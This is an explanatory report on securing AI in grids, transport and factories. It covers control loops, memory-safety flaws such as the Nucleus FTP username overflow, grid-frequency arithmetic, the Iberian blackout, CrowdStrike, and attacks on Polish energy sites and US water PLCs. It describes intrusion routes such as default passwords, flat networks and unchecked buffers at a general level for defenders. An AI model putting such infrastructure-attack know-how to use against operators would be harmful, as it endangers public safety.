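# Security of AI in energy, transport and manufacturing: memory flaws, system-level weaknesses and safeguards

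## Control systems, the AI added to them, and what a memory flaw is

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Power grids, railways, pipelines and factories depend on it. Operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, mostly to forecast demand, inspect products and predict breakdowns, and in a few plants to control valves. Securing that AI means securing the control system it joins and the ordinary software and chips it runs on. A fault in any of these can cause a physical disruption, such as a blackout or a stopped production line, depending on what lies between the faulty computer and the machinery.

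### The control cycle

A control system might keep the water in a tank at a target level of 2,000 millimetres. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors in a fixed cycle. The PLC compares the reading with the target, called the set point, and works out how far to open the inlet valve. The motor on the valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The PLC then takes a new reading and repeats the cycle. NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes in its September 2023 guide to OT security.

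The rule inside the PLC can be very simple. Suppose it is:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 0.05 × (set point − level)

At a level of 2,300 mm the tank is 300 mm too full, so the valve opening drops from 40% to 25%, less water comes in and the level falls. Real controllers usually add terms for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. The valve opening still depends on a few numbers in memory, and the controller acts on a wrong set point just as it would on a correct one.

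Several other machines connect to this loop. Operators use a screen called the human-machine interface to watch the process and change set points. A database called the historian stores the readings over time and supplies most of the data for training AI models. Engineers write the PLC's program on an engineering workstation and load it from there, so whoever controls the workstation can change the control logic.

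The last piece is the safety instrumented system, a separate controller whose only task is to bring a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. For the tank, it might use a second level sensor and a second valve to shut off the inflow at 3,000 mm, whatever the PLC is doing. Engineers traditionally kept such systems physically apart from the rest of the plant. NIST notes that some newer designs let the safety and control systems communicate, or even combine them in one device. This is convenient for operators, who can see the state of both, but it removes some of the separation.

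Larger installations repeat this pattern many times. A refinery or power station typically has a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends set points to many local controllers on one site. Grids, pipelines and railways, which cover long distances, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls remote sites, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends commands back. On a railway, a command may stop a train before it enters a flooded section.

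### The layers of a plant network

Engineers commonly describe a plant's network with the Purdue model, which stacks the equipment in levels according to its distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, matches established and potential uses of AI to each level:

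| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Historians and software that manages production across the site | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
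| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of exported plant data, threat detection |

Predictive models are the main type of AI in levels 0 to 3, while language models are mostly used in levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported.

The levels also guide segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones so that access to one does not give access to the next. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at level 1. Many plants put a buffer zone between the office and the plant floor, and some install a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data out and nothing back in. An AI service that only reads historian data can work over a one-way link, but one that sends set points to the controllers needs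 a path in the other direction.

### Why OT does not follow office rules

Office security emphasizes confidentiality because the usual loss is stolen data. In a plant, a leaked tank reading does little harm by itself, but losing control of the tank can injure people. OT therefore puts safety first, followed by keeping the process running. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. For example, locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department, but in a control room it could prevent an operator from using a critical control during an emergency.

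OT components also stay in service much longer than office computers, commonly 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five. A plant may therefore still rely on devices whose designers never expected them to be connected to the internet. Many have too little memory or processing power for encryption or modern security software, and some run operating systems that their makers no longer support or patch.

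When a patch does exist, installing it is slow. The vendor and the plant both have to test it, because an update that delays a control cycle by a fraction of a second may disrupt the process. Installation often requires a restart, and a continuous process such as a furnace or a chemical line cannot stop at short notice. Operators plan these outages days or weeks ahead, and some plants have only short maintenance windows. In the meantime, they can place a filtering device in front of the vulnerable machine, which may block known attacks but does not remove the flaw. Attackers can therefore exploit a published flaw in a plant long after an office network would have patched it.

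### What the AI does, and where it runs

How much harm a faulty or compromised model can do depends first on whether the AI recommends actions for a person to take (advisory use) or its output drives equipment directly (closed-loop control).

By late 2023, BMW's car plant in Regensburg, Germany, was using machine learning in an advisory role to monitor the conveyors that carry vehicles through assembly. The system checks data that the conveyor controls already produce for irregularities such as odd power consumption. It then alerts maintenance staff, who can take a faulty carrier off the line before it jams. According to BMW, this avoids about 500 minutes of stoppage a year. If the model fails, the likely result is a missed warning or an unnecessary inspection.

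Grid operators are considering similar uses. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support that gives control-room staff recommendations when demand or generation shifts quickly. Having staff review the recommendations is a safeguard, but a weaker one when they have only seconds to decide or have grown used to accepting them.

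Closed-loop control has reached the energy industry too. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In this step, a liquid solvent called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas, and steam then heats the solvent to release them. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score well. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and then introduced them in three phases, leaving the plant's existing control system and safety functions in place. Initial results included a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use and about 5% less power. These are the vendor's own efficiency figures from an evaluation that was still running, and they don't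 show how the agents would behave if someone tampered with their inputs.

The clearest example in transport is the driverless taxi. In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Software in the car turns camera, radar and laser measurements into steering and braking many times a second, too fast for a human to approve each action.

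The Waymo car and the BMW conveyor also differ in where the model runs. The car carries an edge device, a computer that runs an AI model at the site, because it has to keep driving safely when the mobile connection drops. BMW sends its conveyor data to a company cloud platform, which works because a maintenance alert can wait a minute. Cloud models are easier to update and can use far more computing power, but they need a connection out of the plant, and the service stops if the connection or the supplier fails. An edge device avoids that dependence, but it may sit in an unguarded roadside cabinet or substation, and someone has to keep hundreds of such machines patched.

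### How common it is

Good figures on AI in control systems are scarce. The official surveys are the most representative, but they cover AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in some business function between December 2025 and May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with 250 or more employees. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports national sector data from the same survey programme, in which manufacturing ranks in the lower half of industries for AI use and transportation is among the lowest.

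AI adoption in Europe is similar, except that energy is above the overall rate. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses data from Eurostat, the EU statistics office, puts adoption at 20.0% for all companies in 2025, 34% for electricity and utilities, and generally below 12% for a group of sectors that includes transport and storage. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* calls adoption in European manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented".

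Most of the AI in these industries probably isn't used in control systems. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that American firms with AI use it most often in sales and marketing (52%), business strategy (45%) and IT (41%). A utility that uses a chatbot to draft customer letters counts as an AI adopter in these statistics.

Industry surveys cover industrial operations more directly, but their sponsors are less neutral. Cisco, which sells industrial networking equipment, reported in April 2026 that 61% of organisations in its survey used AI in live industrial operations and that 20% did so at a mature scale. Cisco's *Industrial AI progress, pressure and the path to scale* describes a sample of more than 1,000 industrial professionals in 19 countries, but gives the share with live deployments as two-thirds rather than 61%. Differences in wording alone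 cannot explain the gap between 61% and the official figures. Cisco surveyed industrial professionals, whereas the Census sample also includes businesses such as small shops, and people who answer a survey on industrial AI may be keener on it than their peers.

A separate and less common use of AI is protecting plant networks. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports on a survey co-sponsored by Nozomi, a security company, in which 7.9% of respondents had deployed AI for more than one operational technology (OT) security task.

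None of these numbers measures closed-loop control separately. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that manufacturers and grid operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, with early adopters trying out AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Robert Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT security monitoring, so he is well placed to see the trend but also has a commercial interest in it. The Fadhili plant fits his account, but it is unclear how many other plants do.

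### What a memory flaw is

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered bytes, each large enough for one character of plain text, and programs store different values side by side in it. A memory-safety flaw is a programming error that lets software read or write memory it should not access. Such errors are common in C and C++, which leave it largely to the programmer to check that a value fits the space set aside for it. Programmers have long used both languages for firmware, the built-in software of a device, and for the fast inner parts of AI software, even where the outer layer is written in a safer language such as Python.

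In the water tank example, suppose the PLC stores the tank's name in an 8-byte field and the set point directly after it as a 4-byte whole number. A message arrives with a new 12-byte name, "TANK-0010000", and the program copies all of it without checking the length.

| | Bytes 1 to 8 (name) | Bytes 9 to 12 (set point) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | TANK-001 | 2,000 mm |
| After | TANK-001 | 808,464,432 mm |

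The first 8 characters fill the name field, and the last 4, all zeros, overwrite the set point. Computers store the character "0" as the number 48, and four such bytes read as a single number make 808,464,432. The PLC then aims for a water level of about 808 kilometres, so its formula opens the valve fully and the tank fills until the safety system shuts off the inflow. A real controller might well reject such an absurd target. It would be less likely to reject 2,900 mm, which looks reasonable and is just under the safety limit.

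A buffer overflow is a type of out-of-bounds write in which data longer than its allotted space overwrites the memory next to it. An out-of-bounds read returns data from beyond the allotted space. For example, if someone requests 12 bytes from an 8-byte field, the reply includes the 4 bytes that follow the field. In a use-after-free, one part of a program releases a piece of memory, another part stores something new there, and the first part then uses the old address as if it still held the original data. The program might then treat the contents of a new network message as the record of a logged-in user.

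The effect of a memory error depends on which bytes it touches and how much control an attacker has over them. Often the program crashes because it finds invalid data where it expected a valid address. A crash is a nuisance on an office computer, but in a PLC it can halt the control cycle, leaving the outputs frozen or in a preconfigured fallback position. The error can also leak a password or an encryption key, typically through an out-of-bounds read.

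In the worst case, the attacker's own code runs. Memory holds addresses that determine which instructions the processor carries out next, and an attacker who can overwrite one may be able to redirect the program. Running code on a device this way over a network is called remote code execution. Modern operating systems make it considerably harder, for instance by shuffling the layout of memory at each start, but many older controllers lack such defences. The same errors can occur in an inference server, the program that loads a trained AI model and answers requests to it, because it also has to copy data of varying length from outside.

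### Weaknesses that are in no line of code

Some of the most serious problems in a plant would remain even if every bug in its software were fixed. These are system-level weaknesses, which lie in how components are connected and trusted. Suppose a plant installs a predictive-maintenance server at level 3. The server only needs to read the historian, but the installer gives it an account that can also write to the PLCs, because that account already existed. Like many PLCs, these accept any well-formed command from inside their own network without checking who sent it. Anyone who takes over the maintenance server can therefore change the tank's set point, even though every program works as intended.

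NIST says that conventional networks tend to trust anyone already inside the perimeter, and that firewalls between zones do not stop an intruder from moving around within a zone. SANS, a security training organisation, lists weak segmentation and implicit trust among the structural weaknesses that are still widespread in industrial environments and that attackers keep exploiting.

A vendor's patch can correct a memory flaw, however long the plant takes to install it, but it cannot correct an account with too many rights or an unsegmented network. To fix those, the plant has to find out which connections the process needs and remove the others while keeping the system running. The two kinds of problem also make each other worse. A buffer overflow in the maintenance server gives an attacker control of one computer at level 3, and that computer's excessive access to other systems lets the attacker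 reach the valve.

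## How a computer fault becomes a large physical disruption

A computer fault that moves a valve or a circuit breaker can damage equipment. Wiping the computer and restoring a backup, the usual office remedy for a crash or infection, does not repair that damage. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers, which reconnected the machine to the grid while it was out of step. Large equipment is also slow to replace. Manufacturers build big power transformers to order, and delivery commonly takes two years or more.

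Operators also have less time to react. An accounts department can catch up the following week, but glass hardens in a cold furnace, and a grid has to match generation to demand every second. A power outage then disrupts other services. Trains stop, water utilities fall back on emergency generators, and mobile masts stop working once their batteries run down, which makes it harder for repair crews to coordinate. In *Project Inertia* (2023), ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, expects prolonged outages to become national catastrophes within days.

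### How fast a grid loses its balance

The generators in conventional power stations are heavy machines that spin in step with one another. Their speed sets the frequency of the grid, which is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe. If one station drops out, demand stays the same for a moment, and the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining machines, which slow down and lower the frequency. This stored energy is known as inertia. It fills the gap only briefly, but it gives the reserves time to start.

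The frequency initially changes at this rate:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency in hertz per second, f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power suddenly lost, and S is the total rated capacity of the connected machines. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds those machines could deliver their full rated output from their rotation alone, so H × S is the kinetic energy stored across the grid. The equation includes a 2 because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing a machine by 1% releases about 2% of its kinetic energy.

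Suppose H is 4 seconds. If a grid with 250 gigawatts (GW) of running machines loses 3 GW, the frequency starts to fall at

50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 250) = 0.075 Hz per second.

If a small grid with 5 GW of machines loses 0.5 GW, it starts to fall at

50 × 0.5 / (2 × 4 × 5) = 0.625 Hz per second.

The small grid loses one-sixth as much power, but its frequency falls more than eight times as fast because the loss is 10% of its capacity, compared with 1.2% for the large grid. The 3 GW in the first case comes from ARERA (2025), the Italian energy regulator, which gives it as the sudden loss that the fastest reserves of the continental European grid have traditionally been sized to cover.

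The outcome depends on how soon the frequency reaches a danger threshold. In the Nordic grid, massive load shedding, in which automatic equipment cuts off customers to save the rest of the system, starts below 49.0 Hz, according to Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025). If nothing slowed the fall, the large grid in the example would reach 49.0 Hz in about 13 seconds and the small one in 1.6 seconds. The Nordic Analysis Group also notes that a reserve with an activation time of one second affects the frequency only after roughly two seconds. That could be too late to avoid cutting off customers in the small grid, and a control-room operator would be too late in either grid.

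A large grid can split into several smaller ones within seconds if the lines between its regions fail, as has happened repeatedly in Europe. In 2003, a flashover from an overloaded line to a tree in the Alps set off a sequence that cut Italy off from its neighbours. Italy was left about 6.4 GW short and blacked out for between three and more than ten hours, depending on the region. For such splits, ENTSO-E uses a limit of 1 Hz per second on how fast the grid's frequency changes, and it projects that more possible splits will exceed this limit in 2040 than in 2030. One reason is that wind and solar farms connect to the grid through electronics, which by default add no inertia to slow these changes. As spinning machines retire, a computer fault that disconnects a given amount of generation will therefore tend to do more harm, unless operators add fast reserves or other sources of inertia.

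### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E's board chair said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The event is useful here because investigators have reconstructed it almost second by second. Most of the timeline below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The last entry comes from the panel's earlier factual report, as quoted by Enlit, an energy industry publication.

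| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses |

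The cascade took 26 seconds, and only the last seven came after the second loss. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The outage affected around 60 million people, some of whom spent hours on stranded trains.

Excess voltage drove this cascade, so the frequency formula describes only part of the event. When voltage rises too far, a generator's protective equipment disconnects it to prevent damage. Many of the Spanish generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and triggered the next. Spain's grid also had devices called shunt reactors that lower the voltage, but staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because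 cutting off customers makes up for a shortage of power but does not lower the voltage. It can even raise the voltage, since lightly loaded lines tend to push it up.

ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Many wind and solar farms could not adjust to changes in voltage, some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required, and many protection settings did not match the rules or the system's needs. Someone who wanted to cause a similar cascade would have to find the grid in a comparably weak state or weaken it first, which is far harder than breaking into a single solar farm. But if the grid is already that weak, a modest local fault may be enough, whatever its cause.

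### One flaw in a hundred sites

A grid can usually survive the loss of any one power station because its operators plan for that. They find it harder to plan for a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a flaw, supplier or dependency.

If 100 sites each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, reserves that can cover ten failures will fall short roughly once in 160 million years. But if all 100 run the same software, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw in it that stops every site at once, the reserves will fall short once in 100 years, even though the average number of failures per year is still one.

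Even if only 1% of each site's risk comes from the common software and the other 99% is its own, all the sites would fail together once in 10,000 years, about 16,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. A utility that judges its risk from the failure record of individual sites would see almost no difference between the two cases.

The clearest real example involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of intrusion. The update was a file of detection rules, one of which referred to a 21st input value, but the component that applied the rules received only 20. It read past the end of the list (an out-of-bounds read), and the invalid data caused a crash. CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the mismatch had existed for months. Earlier rules had accepted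 any value in the 21st position, so the component had never needed to read it.

When an ordinary program has this error, usually only that program crashes. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the entire computer crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Repair took much longer because technicians often had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

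Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Tesla paused some production lines, according to news reports. Parametrix, an insurer of cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft. These companies had installed Falcon for security, and it probably did make most of them safer the rest of the year. If hundreds of plants downloaded an AI model or inference server from one supplier, they would depend on that supplier in the same way.

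### Attacks on energy, transport and manufacturing

Deliberate attacks have so far caused less physical disruption than the Iberian blackout, though some have been very expensive. The best-documented recent case in energy happened in Poland on 29 December 2025. During frost and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

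At each farm, the attackers got in through a combined firewall and remote-access device that was reachable from the internet and did not require a second login factor. Many of the devices behind it still had their factory-set passwords. The attackers disabled the controllers that link each farm to its grid operator, in most cases by loading corrupted firmware. The farms kept generating power, but the operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. According to CERT Polska, even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ΔP in the formula would have been too small for a system of that size. At the larger of the two heat and power plants, which serves nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the plant's computers.

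The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, got further. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces it to one of the wind farms. The farm and the heat plant both had equipment on a private mobile network that a grid operator used to reach remote sites, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. From the wind farm, the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that was connected to the plant's control network and still had its default password. They explored the control network for a week and then, at about 7:00 on 29 December, stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

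The plant's staff began recovery work at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers, reloaded the control programs from backups and restarted the plant after a short outage. No customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska gives no figure for the cost. At first the plant blamed contractors doing maintenance there, and it reported the stoppage only for information. Other plants may have attributed similar incidents to ordinary faults.

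Most of the known steps in the Polish attack relied on default passwords and misplaced trust between networks. A software flaw may also have helped. Some of the firewalls had earlier been vulnerable to remote code execution, and investigators could not establish how the attackers got into the wind farm's mobile router. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blames the attack on a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to a different Russian group, Sandworm.

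The main transport case began on the night of 19 September 2025, when ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, hit systems behind MUSE. This product, made by the American company Collins Aerospace, lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Several airports, including Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin, had trouble at once because they all relied on this one supplier. Aircraft and air traffic control kept working throughout, but staff wrote out boarding passes and baggage tags by hand, and Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of their departures on the third day. Disruption lasted several days, and more than a week in Berlin. Collins's parent company, RTX, told investors that it did not expect a material financial effect, but this did not cover the costs to airlines and passengers, for which there is no reliable total. RTX did not explain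 how the attackers got in.

In manufacturing, the shutdown of Jaguar Land Rover was far more costly. The British carmaker discovered an intrusion at the end of August 2025 and switched off its IT systems to contain it. Without them it could not order parts, schedule production or register finished cars. Its factories in the UK and abroad stopped production for about five weeks, until a phased restart began on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the shutdown cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers with no other large customer. The company recorded £196 million in direct costs for the quarter of the intrusion.

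A group of young hackers claimed responsibility, but Jaguar Land Rover has not published a technical account of the attack. The Centre's estimate comes from a model rather than a sum of invoices. The Centre said the estimate would be higher if the attackers had done significant damage to the factories' operational technology. The most expensive of these incidents may therefore have stopped the machinery without anyone tampering with it.

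### Water controllers and a British power plant in 2026

Attacks in 2026 have directly targeted controllers. In April, US agencies warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting internet-connected PLCs at water and energy organisations. Tom's Hardware's *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert* (2026) reports that a few cases had led to downtime and financial loss. By the end of July, CISA was seeing a significant increase in attacks on water utilities. According to its alert, reproduced in Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*, the attackers simply changed the controllers' passwords to lock out the operators, then changed the network addresses so that the devices dropped off the network. Some utilities had to run their plants by hand for long periods, and some communities received boil-water notices.

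Even well-run utilities were exposed, because vendors or contractors had installed mobile modems that put some of the controllers online. Nobody had recorded these modems, so the utilities' routine scans missed them. US officials also said the hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of device.

The physical effects were limited. In some towns the attackers disturbed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Officials can issue such a notice without finding the water unsafe, because low pressure can let contaminants into the pipes.

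Much less is known about a British case from the same summer. In August 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that Iran-linked hackers had shut down a small UK power plant for four days in July. Other news articles, including Stan's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026), repeat the claim about Iran but rely on the *Telegraph*, so they do not independently confirm it. The government said the UK's energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). Losing a small plant should have very little effect on a grid that can cope with the sudden loss of its largest power station.

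Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached had not become public. Mueller has medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Without a technical report like the Polish ones, it is impossible to tell whether the hackers stopped the generator themselves or the owner shut it down as a precaution, so the four days may not reflect the extent of the damage.

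### When data centres disconnect

AI relies on electricity from the grid, which increasingly depends on how AI data centres behave. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and it has backup batteries and diesel generators. When it switches to them, its demand disappears from the grid almost instantly.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, home to the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load then disconnected at once, which the utility had neither ordered nor expected. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in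 North America, warns operators that even faults that protective equipment clears normally can have this effect.

The reason was a setting in the data centres' backup systems that Bauer (2025), in the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls "3 strikes you're out". The backup system rides through one or two voltage dips, but after a third within a short time it takes over the supply until someone reconnects the site by hand. This rule is sensible for a single building with expensive computers. But when dozens of neighbouring buildings follow it and experience the same dips, they disconnect from the grid together, a common-cause failure in which every device works as designed.

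A sudden loss of demand raises the grid's frequency, the opposite of what happens when a power station is lost. In the formula, the missing load becomes surplus power, which speeds up the generators. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that the voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators have long planned for the loss of large power stations, but not for losing so much demand at once. The 2024 event did not raise the frequency dangerously, and the voltage was the greater concern. Rising voltage also brought down the Iberian grid.

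A second disconnection of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. The largest so far, on 22 July 2026, was about 3 GW, according to Power Magazine. That is the largest sudden imbalance that continental Europe's fastest reserves are sized to cover. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30-minute limit. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said that the fault had cleared normally and that the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

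AI training can also disturb the grid while the data centre stays connected. Thousands of chips calculate at full power and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand swings up and down within seconds. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reports a warning from scientists at Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI that these swings can physically damage grid equipment. However, the figures for the Virginia disconnections cover data centres of every kind and do not separate out the AI load.

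These disconnections began with ordinary electrical faults, but they suggest that an attacker could disturb the grid without attacking a power station. The attacker could instead make many data centres disconnect at once, for example through a flaw in widely used power-management software. The defence is partly electrical, because a grid that can absorb an accidental loss of 3 GW can also absorb a deliberate one of the same size.

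NERC issued its highest level of alert about large loads such as data centres in May 2026, after seeing load drops and power swings that developed within seconds and left "little or no room for real-time responses" (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). An earlier, lower-level alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. The new alert sets out seven actions, including better models of how data centres behave during a fault. Companies must reply to it but face no penalty for not carrying out the actions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC is preparing mandatory standards for data centres, which would need approval from the US federal energy regulator.

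## Memory flaws in industrial controllers

A PLC drives machinery directly, so a memory error in one has a shorter path to a physical effect than an error in a plant's servers. Controllers and similar level 1 devices were also the most common subject of CISA's industrial security advisories in 2025, according to Forescout (2026), a US network security vendor. CISA published a record 508 of these advisories that year, covering 2,155 flaws of all kinds.

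### Why controllers are prone to these flaws

Most controller firmware is written in C or C++, which leave length checks to the programmer. Most of the chances to miss a check are in the network services, because they accept messages of varying length, whereas a sensor reading in the control logic always takes up the same number of bytes. A PLC may have a web page for its settings, a file-transfer service for maintenance staff and several industrial protocols.

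An office computer gives each program its own region of memory, called an address space, so a fault in one program usually crashes only that program. Many small controllers run everything in a single address space because separating the tasks takes extra hardware and processor time. A fault in the file-transfer service can then overwrite a set point or stop the control cycle, much as the CrowdStrike error took down whole computers. Some newer PLCs keep their network services separate from the control logic, but plants replace controllers slowly.

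Desktop systems also have defences that work after an overflow has begun. They put a check value behind a buffer and stop the program if that value changes, and they block instructions from running in memory meant for data. Older controllers often have neither defence, and they don't shuffle their memory layout at each start. Two units of the same model with the same firmware therefore have the same layout, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. Addresses differ between models, so an attacker usually has to adapt the attack for each one.

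Most PLC makers buy or borrow their TCP/IP stack, the software that splits messages into packets and reassembles them. According to dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues in *NUCLEUS:13*, these stacks have so many flaws because much of the code is decades old and many of its functions respond to anyone on the network without requiring a login.

### An unchecked username

Their study examined the stack in Nucleus, a real-time operating system for small devices. The most severe of the 13 flaws they found, listed as CVE-2021-31886 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, affects the Nucleus FTP server, which is used to transfer files to and from a device.

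A user logging in to an FTP server sends a username, then a password. The Nucleus server copies the username into a fixed-size area of memory without properly checking its length. This area is on the call stack, where a program keeps temporary values and the address of the instruction to return to when it finishes the current task. An overlong username can overwrite both, which may crash the device or let an attacker run their own code.

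A strong password does not prevent the overflow, which happens before the password is entered. The study found the same kind of error in two other FTP commands that are available only after login. CISA's *Siemens Nucleus RTOS TCP/IP Stack* rates those two flaws 8.8 and the username flaw 9.8 on the standard severity scale from 0 to 10. If the maintenance staff can do without the FTP server, turning it off removes all three problems.

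One programming error in Nucleus reached several manufacturers because many device makers had built the software into their own firmware. An American company released Nucleus in 1993, and it passed to Mentor Graphics in 2002 and to Siemens in 2017. NVD's *CVE-2021-31886*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists several Siemens building controllers as affected. The flaw also affects PLCs from WAGO, a German manufacturer, and CISA lists Capital VSTAR, a Siemens software platform for car electronics, as affected too.

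Nobody has a reliable count of the affected devices. According to Siemens' website, Nucleus was in more than three billion devices, but the researchers think most of those are components such as the radio chips in phones. Forescout's *New Critical Vulnerabilities Found on Nucleus TCP/IP Stack* reports about 5,500 devices from 16 vendors on the networks of 127 customers. That is a minimum, since it covers only networks that Forescout's products monitor.

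Before the study, the supplier had fixed the username flaw and about half of the others in newer versions of Nucleus, but without assigning CVE numbers. Device makers therefore had no warning that their older copies were dangerous, and the researchers found the username flaw in a WAGO controller with current firmware. Even an announced fix reaches a plant only after the device maker has built it into new firmware.

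To show how a controller crash could affect a railway, the researchers connected a WAGO controller to a model train and a sensor at a model station. The controller normally stopped the train when the sensor detected it. After they crashed the controller through the FTP flaw, the train went through the station without stopping. WAGO controllers are used on railways, including for station automation and track signalling. But real signalling systems normally have a separate mechanism that stops trains when equipment fails, and the model had none. The experiment shows that a controller crash can disable a control function. The risk of a collision depends on whether the railway relies on a single ordinary controller for that function.

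A crash is also easier to repeat than a takeover. The same message can crash many controllers with the flaw, but changing a process in a chosen way requires knowing the particular site.

### The same code in many products

Nucleus is one of several network stacks in which researchers found sets of flaws between 2019 and 2021. The security company Armis published the first set, URGENT/11. Most of the entries below come from the overview by dos Santos and colleagues.

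| Set of flaws | Year | Network stack | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| URGENT/11 | 2019 | IPnet | 11 |
| Ripple20 | 2020 | Treck | 19 |
| AMNESIA:33 | 2020 | uIP, FNET, picoTCP, Nut/Net | 33 |
| INFRA:HALT | 2021 | NicheStack | 14 |
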